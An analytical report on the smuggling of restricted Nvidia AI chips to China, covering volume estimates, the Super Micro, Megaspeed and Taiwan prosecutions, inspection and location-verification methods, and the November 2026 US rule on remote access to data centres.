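The resale count has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The blend's median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median than to the diversion median, even though the blend gives more weight to the diversion count. This is because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging random draws from two such distributions pushes the median up.

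Five of the alleged cases appear in both counts, so the two share some evidence. Both would also miss a buyer that brings in chips through its own front company and never offers them for sale, because a reporter posing as a customer would not find it. Epoch AI considers such buyers a small part of the trade because all the diversion cases known so far went through middlemen. But capable buyers with their own supply lines are the least likely to be discovered, so their absence from the known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

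### Two other estimates

CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and ship them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy a large number of chips directly from a server maker, and send some of them to China. The second route fairly closely matches what investigators later alleged about the biggest schemes.

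ChinaTalk took over the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a simulation of its own for 2025. The table gives the medians in H100e.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two figures for 2024 come from the same count of chips. ChinaTalk treats each chip as one H100e, while Epoch AI's conversion accounts for about a third of the chips in the CNAS model being older A100s. For 2025, the estimates differ mainly on which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half were of the B200's generation, while ChinaTalk assumes more were H100s. Epoch AI's figures for the two years don't quite add up to its total because they are medians, which generally don't sum.

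The three estimates agree more closely than one might expect, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale count both build on CNAS's work, and all three estimates draw on many of the same newspaper interviews. The two later estimates also rely on the Super Micro indictment. News of the indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, and another prosecution might cause a similar change.

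CNAS and ChinaTalk both estimate that smuggling is substantial. In CNAS's model, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents is about as much as all the compute China has ever legally imported from American companies.

### How much of the trade a few schemes hold

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions has twelve entries, and they differ enormously in size.

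| Alleged smuggler | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro defendants | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 126 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 19 |
| A college student | 2 |

The two largest of the twelve evaders hold about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, or 89%, while the three smallest hold fewer than 150 combined. If the real trade is distributed like this, we can infer almost nothing about its volume from the number of evaders, and a control that drove out the ten smallest would stop only about a tenth of the chips.

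The 89% figure depends on allegations that may not hold up. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling and that Nvidia later announced it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the Super Micro case alone would still account for 82% of the rest. But the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, though it also alleges that most of them went there. Counting only the $510 million and assuming the same mix of chips reduces Super Micro's share to about half.

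Smaller cases also involved fewer smuggled chips than their headline figures imply. The $160 million figure for Operation Gatekeeper includes both attempted and completed exports. That sum would buy almost 6,000 chips at around $27,000 each, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that the plea agreement indicates reached China. Some news reports ignored the difference. CyberScoop, for instance, reported that the company had sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses.

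Large schemes may also be over-represented among the known cases. They have more employees and bank transfers that can expose them, and prosecutors and editors prefer large cases to small ones. Suppose half the volume in very large schemes comes to light but only a twentieth of the volume in small ones. Epoch AI's list would then imply true totals of about 504,000 H100e in large schemes and 600,000 in small ones, with large schemes making up 46% of the volume.

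"William," one of the brokers on the list, arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia's rules required an on-site inspection to confirm that the servers were properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless counts the chips as smuggled. A large order may well expose a buyer to a check, as the exposure argument predicts, but someone also has to notice that the customer is fake.

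The error could also be in the other direction. Grunewald cites, at second hand, two people who said that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies. That would be more than half of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has established how many of these chips Megaspeed itself bought.

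The known cases provide less evidence about the smugglers' mark-up, on which the hardening argument depends. In 2024 Leslie Zhou's chips, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million, a mark-up of roughly 100%, and "Mike" sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a mark-up of roughly 28%. Epoch AI's list doesn't give both figures for any 2025 case, so it can't show whether the H20 ban made smuggling more profitable.

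### Trade records and purchase notices

All these estimates start from people who were caught or who gave information. Customs statistics provide another source of evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared China's and Malaysia's records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

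Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a trader has good reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia, which cooperates with Washington, and much less reason to mislead those in China, where the goods are legal. But the gap could also have an innocent explanation. Malaysia might record a shipment as going to Hong Kong if it stopped there on the way, while China recorded it as coming from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The evidence therefore supports little more than the title's wording, "consistent with".

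If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at Super Micro's prices, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of these chips could also appear in the list of alleged cases, so the two figures can't be added. The method is useful because it works even when each smuggler's paperwork looks perfect, but it measures only volume and can't identify the smugglers.

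Individual trade records include names, mostly of small traders. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. An earlier search by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records, found six shipments worth $642,060. One trail ran through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron in China.

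These shipments are tiny compared with a gap of $3.2 billion. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. This kind of search will first find smugglers careless enough to write "H100" on a customs form, and it would keep finding them even if most of the trade had moved to people who write something else.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examines Chinese purchase contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large contracts for many kinds of equipment, filled by regional resellers that weren't authorized to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, bought four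 A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely.

### What is known about state involvement

There is strong evidence that China tolerates chip smuggling. Sellers advertise restricted chips openly, and Chinese customs apparently recorded billions of dollars of servers that Malaysia did not record. State bodies have also requested the chips by name. Costello (2026), in a study for WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies involved in the purchases. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on the Chinese military's official procurement channels.

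These purchases show that some buyers are linked to the state, but they don't show that the state organises the smuggling. No system comparable to the Soviet collection system is publicly known for AI chips. An army unit that publishes a notice for A100s doesn't fear trouble at home for getting them. The firms that answer the notice find their own way around the American rules, and Costello concludes that the controls caused them friction and shortages without stopping them.

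US officials suspect the Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, according to Grunewald. If a court agreed, the case that Beijing directs the smuggling would be much stronger, at least for that company. Other evidence points against state direction. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 are hard to reconcile with a plan to obtain every American chip, though they could be consistent with a plan to obtain only the best. Several of the largest known orders also came from ordinary businesses, including the appliance company.

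The sources can't show whether state-linked buyers became a larger part of the trade as the rules tightened. C4ADS named 12 such buyers in 2024, and Costello traced 374 companies in 2026, but Costello's figure includes suppliers and shell companies and comes from a search specifically for military and government purchases.

### Whom the United States has prosecuted

By 1 December 2026, American prosecutors had brought five main cases against 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The alleged amounts range from under $4 million to $2.5 billion.

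The Janford Realtor case, named after the Florida front company, is one of the smallest. OODA Loop put the transactions at about $3.89 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that one of the Americans, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. One of the Chinese defendants was in Florida on a student visa.

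Prosecutors described four planned exports in that case. The first two sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped the other two, according to The Edge Singapore. This is one of the few cases where investigators clearly interrupted a scheme rather than only reconstructing it afterwards. The 400 chips equal 126 H100e, about 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole trade.

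The smuggling uncovered by Operation Gatekeeper was about forty times larger by value. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Agents arrested two other men: Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Prosecutors alleged that some members of the network bought chips from American suppliers while others repackaged or shipped them, and traced more than $50 million in transfers from China (FOX 26 Houston, *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*).

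In autumn 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). The owner, Greg Lui, faces a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to Hart (2026) in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*. The defendants in the far bigger Super Micro case include a co-founder of the company. A contractor in that case pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026.

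Most of these defendants had a real business, or access to one, that gave them a reason to buy servers. They were more capable than the 2024 sellers who stocked a few dozen chips, but American agents could arrest nearly all of them. The universities, army units and companies that ended up with the chips are not among the defendants. The prosecutions therefore cover only evaders whom American courts can reach, and are weak evidence of whether better-protected evaders are taking over the trade.

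Even then, a conviction isn't certain. In one of the five cases, a judge excluded key evidence. In another, in Los Angeles, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. BIS announced in November 2026 that it would require a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

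The money at stake gives smugglers an advantage over the people looking for them. CNAS calculated that three deals reported in 2024 together likely made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all U.S. export controls.

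## The Super Micro, Megaspeed and Taiwan server cases, and what exposed them

The people behind the largest alleged schemes already worked in the legal chip trade, so they could order thousands of servers without arousing suspicion and knew who would check the orders. American prosecutors have charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, and one of them has pleaded guilty. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is under criminal investigation and denies smuggling. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers.

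### Super Micro and its customer in Southeast Asia

A court in Manhattan unsealed the Super Micro indictment on 19 March 2026. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm called Company-1 in the indictment bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

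Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement, and US authorities had not publicly accused either company when the article appeared in May.

Company-1 accounted for about 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China (2026). Its growth drew the attention of Super Micro's compliance staff, who audited it and paused shipments in October 2024, after it had brought in nearly $100 million in one quarter. They paused shipments again in April 2025, quickly lifted the hold, and ordered another review in August.

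Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds and weaken the audits. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in the August review. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

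A separate board inquiry in 2024 also missed the scheme. The inquiry reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone knew of diversion (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). A sample that small could easily miss even a very large customer. If one transaction in 20 was with Company-1, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43% chance of including any of them.

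Several days after the August 2025 audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. It is unclear what first made BIS suspicious. That December, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the stored servers. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas for the visit, and the footage became some of the best evidence in the case.

The checks probably slowed the trade even when they didn't uncover it. OBON's recorded imports fell steeply around the time of the October 2024 pause. They picked up again in 2025 and climbed in April and May, just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for chip sales to Thailand. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May, equal to a fifth of Company-1's purchases over two years.

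Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the case about the Nvidia chips: "Let us run fast before May 13!" The message is unusually direct evidence that an announced rule can speed up evasion before it takes effect, although the April ban on the H20 and the arrival of the B200 may also have raised demand. The Trump administration then dropped the rule.

Arrests elsewhere seem to have had little effect on the men. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of new chip-smuggling arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with a string of sobbing emojis and kept working with the others. Prosecutors also say the group took more care over secrecy as the orders continued. If so, at least some evaders get better at hiding under pressure, which is a separate effect from careless ones dropping out.

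Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, which Constantin described in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and adds that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His plea doesn't prove the $2.5 billion figure or the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its board reported in August 2026 that it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

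### Megaspeed's imports and the chips that auditors counted

The Megaspeed investigation began before the Super Micro indictment but has produced less that a court could test. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The department requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead, and its criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

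Much of the suspicion concerns the roughly 50,000 imported chips that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find at first. If Nvidia is right that nearly all of them were in other warehouses, the auditors raised a false alarm by looking in too few places. But a later count can't show where a chip was on the day of the earlier visit. To establish that, someone would have to match serial numbers to import records and find logs of when and where each chip was running.

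Super Micro's auditors allegedly made the opposite mistake and counted servers that weren't there. Counts can therefore be wrong in either direction, and so could the "comprehensive census" of its chips that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead. The company says it cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

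Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025, according to Bloomberg findings that Stanciuc reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would be roughly 44,000 H100e. The imports were not necessarily illegal, and some may have come from earlier orders. But they show that one seller's refusal to supply a buyer achieves little when the buyer can also go to server makers, distributors and resellers.

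Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any chips imported by SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, were re-exported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Senior House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce Department's inquiry or whether Nvidia contacted the investigators. These are only questions so far, and the Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

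### The Taiwan charges

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers that use the B300, a newer chip related to the B200. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Such a server usually holds eight chips, so the 74 would contain about 590 chips, or somewhat under 1,400 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. That is about 1% of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro defendants.

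The case matters more for who was involved than for its size. Nvidia employees were reportedly among the accused (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). A few weeks earlier, Taiwanese authorities had detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company, probably as part of the same investigation. If the charges hold up, insiders were recruited even for a fairly modest quantity of chips.

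The sales are very unlikely to have lasted much more than a year, because the B300 reached customers only in the second half of 2025. By then Super Micro had audited Company-1 more than once. The Taiwanese investigation became public about three months after the American indictment, so one case may have led to the other, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Taiwan's action also changes who can make arrests. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but jailing a foreigner takes an indictment and extradition, and Chang has so far stayed out of an American court. Local prosecutors don't need to extradite suspects. Other Asian governments have been slower to bring cases, though Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

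### Why size protects a scheme and also exposes it

To move thousands of servers, a smuggler needs someone inside the supply chain to approve the orders, a business that could plausibly use them, and a seller willing to keep shipping. These also help the orders pass routine checks. When a customer places a tenth order, the previous nine can reassure a compliance officer. In the Super Micro case, a board member was also allegedly available to answer compliance questions.

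The same arrangements also create witnesses and records. Company-1's executives, several brokers and a logistics firm all handled part of the alleged scheme, and prosecutors later obtained encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed quantities and destinations. The payments went through banks in New York. By contrast, a trader who carries 50 chips across a border may leave little evidence beyond a false invoice.

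A small model shows how these effects compare. Suppose each participant would, on average, expose the scheme once in 20 years by confessing, quarrelling or leaving a record that someone finds. A scheme with *n* participants then lasts 20/*n* years on average. A scheme in which three people move 500 chips a year would last nearly seven years and move about 3,300 chips. One in which 20 people move 70,000 a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI's estimate implies for Super Micro, would last only one year but move 70,000 chips.

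Large schemes are therefore easier to expose but still much more harmful, as long as volume grows faster than the number of people who know about the scheme. The invented figures are based on the assumption that participants act independently, which overstates investigators' chances because real conspirators share the profits and watch one another.

The three cases are mixed evidence for the exposure argument. Company-1's rapid growth triggered the first audit, but the largest alleged shipments came six months after that audit.

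### Physical inspection

Inspectors who visit a data centre can see whether the chips are there if they do more than count boxes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends precautions such as checking the credentials of the people present, looking for signs of tampering, and making sure that the equipment works. Switching on a few machines would probably have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro warehouses. If 74 of 130 servers were replicas, five servers picked at random would include at least one replica 98.7% of the time.

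Small diversions from a large, working data centre are harder to find. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a cheaper alternative to a visit, in which BIS picks chips by serial number and gives the owner a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy. If an operator had sent a tenth of its chips to China, a random request for 30 would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time. The method needs a register of who owns each chip, which does not exist yet.

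Inspecting small resellers is a poor use of staff because there are so many of them and they rarely keep the goods for long. Inspection works much better against corporate schemes, which have to maintain the appearance of a real data centre. It is nearly useless against a state-protected buyer in China, where American officials can't enter a building without Beijing's consent.

BIS would struggle to inspect many sites in any case. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, which they think would not be enough, and only part of that money would go to enforcement. They suggest that private auditors could take on much of the work if BIS accredited them, which it doesn't yet do. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment is a reason not to let the seller or the company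 under inspection choose the auditor.

### What sellers can find out

Sellers see the orders before anyone else, but American law gives them only a limited reason to check them. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with chips unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them. A seller must ask questions when there are warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid information. But a seller who asks and receives a false lease may well have met the standard.

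*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, treats the Super Micro case as a clear failure of self-policing. That is a fair judgement of the outcome, but a little hard on Super Micro's compliance staff, who picked out the right customer and stopped its shipments at least twice. People with an interest in the sales could allegedly get the shipments restarted. If sellers had been required to report every such hold to BIS, the government would have received the first warning in October 2024.

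Nvidia's record on smuggling is mixed. It used to dismiss reports of smuggling as "tall tales", and FDD also quotes its claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It now says that its checks have led to prosecutions, and a spokesperson pointed Bloomberg to a scheme through Thailand that investigators stopped. But two of its official partners in Singapore have come under government scrutiny, and it cut off Megaspeed only after the Commerce Department asked for its records on the company. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board.

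Better customer checks should work best against small and careless resellers. Software can compare company filings and find that a new firm shares an owner with a blacklisted one, or that a supposed data centre operator has no data centre. But insiders can prepare the documents such a check requires, and a state-backed buyer with time and money can set up a company with real customers, which would pass because most of what it told the seller would be true.

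### Paying informers

Because large schemes depend on many people, a government can try paying some of them to report what they know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act of 2025, senators proposed rewards for people who report export violations.

Rewards for informants suit corporate schemes well. If a server maker paid a $500 million fine, a 10% share would be $50 million, more than a warehouse manager or a junior auditor could expect to earn by keeping quiet. In the model above, a reward that doubled each participant's chance of exposing the scheme would halve both how long it lasted and how many chips got through. Even the possibility of a reward might make organisers involve fewer people, which would limit how many chips they could move.

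A fine on a front company with no money wouldn't pay for a tipster's reward, so BIS would need a fund that pools penalties from many cases. Small resellers are poor targets for the same reason, unless annoyed competitors report them. Each tip also takes staff time to investigate, and BIS has little to spare.

State protection weakens rewards for informers more fundamentally, because an employee in Shenzhen who reports an army supplier to the Americans risks far more than a job. In the model, if only five of the 20 participants live where they can safely talk, the scheme lasts four years on average instead of one. Those five probably handle the goods outside China, so an informer may expose the supply route without knowing anything about the final user.

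### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Location verification checks where chips are without relying on anyone's honesty. An advanced AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

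Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, and probably within 400 km, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but a reply from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, would take at least 13 milliseconds because Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

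A slow reply proves much less, because the delay might only mean that the network was busy. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km of the server, a range that can include both Kuala Lumpur and much of China. Timing alone can therefore show that a chip is near a trusted server, but not that it is somewhere forbidden. An operator can hide a chip's location by adding delay, but can't make a distant chip seem close.

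Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed links could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else if the server estimates distance from typical internet speeds. For example, if a 15-millisecond response counts as proof that a chip is within 700 km, a chip in Hainan with a very direct connection might pass. A faster link can't defeat a check based on the speed of light, but that check needs more trusted servers close to the data centres.

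The timing argument also fails if someone copies a chip's key to another device near the server or takes control of the server. Nor does it show who is using the chip. But the method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

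Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. It will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Operators can choose whether to use it. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in September Avellar and Grunewald still described it as under consideration. The bill will lapse if both chambers haven't passed it when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

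### Whether location checks could make smuggling negligible

If every server sold to Company-1 had been required to respond from Southeast Asia within three months, BIS might have noticed the diversion after the first big quarter, when sales were around $100 million, or about 4% of the eventual total. Liaw and Chang could allegedly get a compliance hold lifted, but they could not have made a server in China respond to a computer in Bangkok quickly enough to pass as one in Southeast Asia.

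However, Company-1 claimed to be keeping servers in warehouses, and a boxed server can't respond to a location check. The checks would have found nothing unless the rules also set a deadline for installing the machines. The same is true of servers in transit. An honest operator may wait months for a building or a power connection, so a short deadline would produce many false alarms, while a long one would give smugglers time to place another order.

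When chips have a deadline to respond, a failure to respond is informative. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips might lose contact with around 450 a year for innocent reasons. Losing contact with 20,000 would require an explanation.

Voluntary software gives a weaker signal because smugglers won't install it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large operators are smuggling. If 90% of the honest operators use the software and none of the smugglers do, 109 operators remain outside the system, and only about 9% of them are smugglers. If 99% of the honest operators use it, about 20 remain outside, and half are smugglers. The exposure argument therefore holds only once nearly all honest buyers use the software, which probably takes a legal requirement.

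Coverage of older chips by location checks will stay poor for years. An update could add the checks to some chips already in use, but owners would have to install it, and those with smuggled chips have good reason not to.

Most smugglers are less likely than a state to tamper with chips. Copying a well-protected key out of one chip may take a laboratory and specialists, and the work would have to succeed on thousands of chips to matter. A government that wants 100,000 chips might think that worth the expense, but a reseller in Shenzhen is unlikely to try. This part of the control would therefore most affect the evaders who were already easiest to deal with.

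If BIS learned that 5,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company were running in China, it could stop further sales to that company, fine it, and ask Malaysia to investigate, but it couldn't seize the chips or turn them off. A remote switch would make it possible to disable them, but Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should not have one because hackers could exploit it.

The main benefit would therefore come from stopping the next order, and this would change which schemes are worth running. A smuggler could use each front company once and abandon it when its chips stop reporting. At $100 million per company, matching Company-1's $2.5 billion would take 25 companies, each with a believable data centre and someone willing to sign for it. That would be hard for a private broker and easier for a state.

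On this evidence, mandatory checks with an installation deadline could make repeated large-scale diversion through a single buyer rare. Calling diversion "negligible" would be an overstatement as long as old chips remain outside the system and buyers in China can keep the chips that reach them. The checks also wouldn't affect a chip that stays in Malaysia and is used remotely by a customer in Shanghai.

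## Rented computing power and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad sends its data and code to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and downloads the result, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Until November 2026, US export rules did not restrict most of this trade.

### Why renting was lawful

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a licence.

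The 2023 rules required a licence before a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy H100s, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary. Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who would otherwise have to get around the limits on physical exports.

The House of Representatives tried to close this gap on 12 January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill has not become law. BIS used its existing authority to control the chips that go into a data centre instead of the rental of computing power.

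### How much Chinese companies rented

There seems to be no public estimate of the total. BIS gave no quantity when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The limited evidence available comes from individual companies and from the business that stopped.

iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on an American blacklist, was an early renter. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the company gained access to Nvidia's A100s through cloud providers and third parties. Online retailers and social media companies probably rented too, since BIS wrote an exemption with their systems in mind.

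Some data centres depended heavily on Chinese customers. At the start of November 2026, Nvidia was telling its data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia probably set this limit because some partners were near it. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identified Malaysian projects that rely on Chinese demand as the most exposed.

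The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, which counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If one H100e rents for an assumed $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, that sum would pay for some 240,000 H100e on three-year contracts. That is over a third of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. But the figure covers planned business, not existing rentals, and some of it may have had nothing to do with Chinese customers.

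### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

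"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100e, or about 330 B200s, which is 41 servers of eight chips each.

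That is under 1% of the chips in the largest data centres, but a patient developer could still use a rental below the limit to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 of 2024, though not one of the largest models of 2026. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 760 such chips could supply in about five months.

Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if that owner had no part in the original purchase.

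Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much more to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips than to one that plans to run its present machines until they wear out.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

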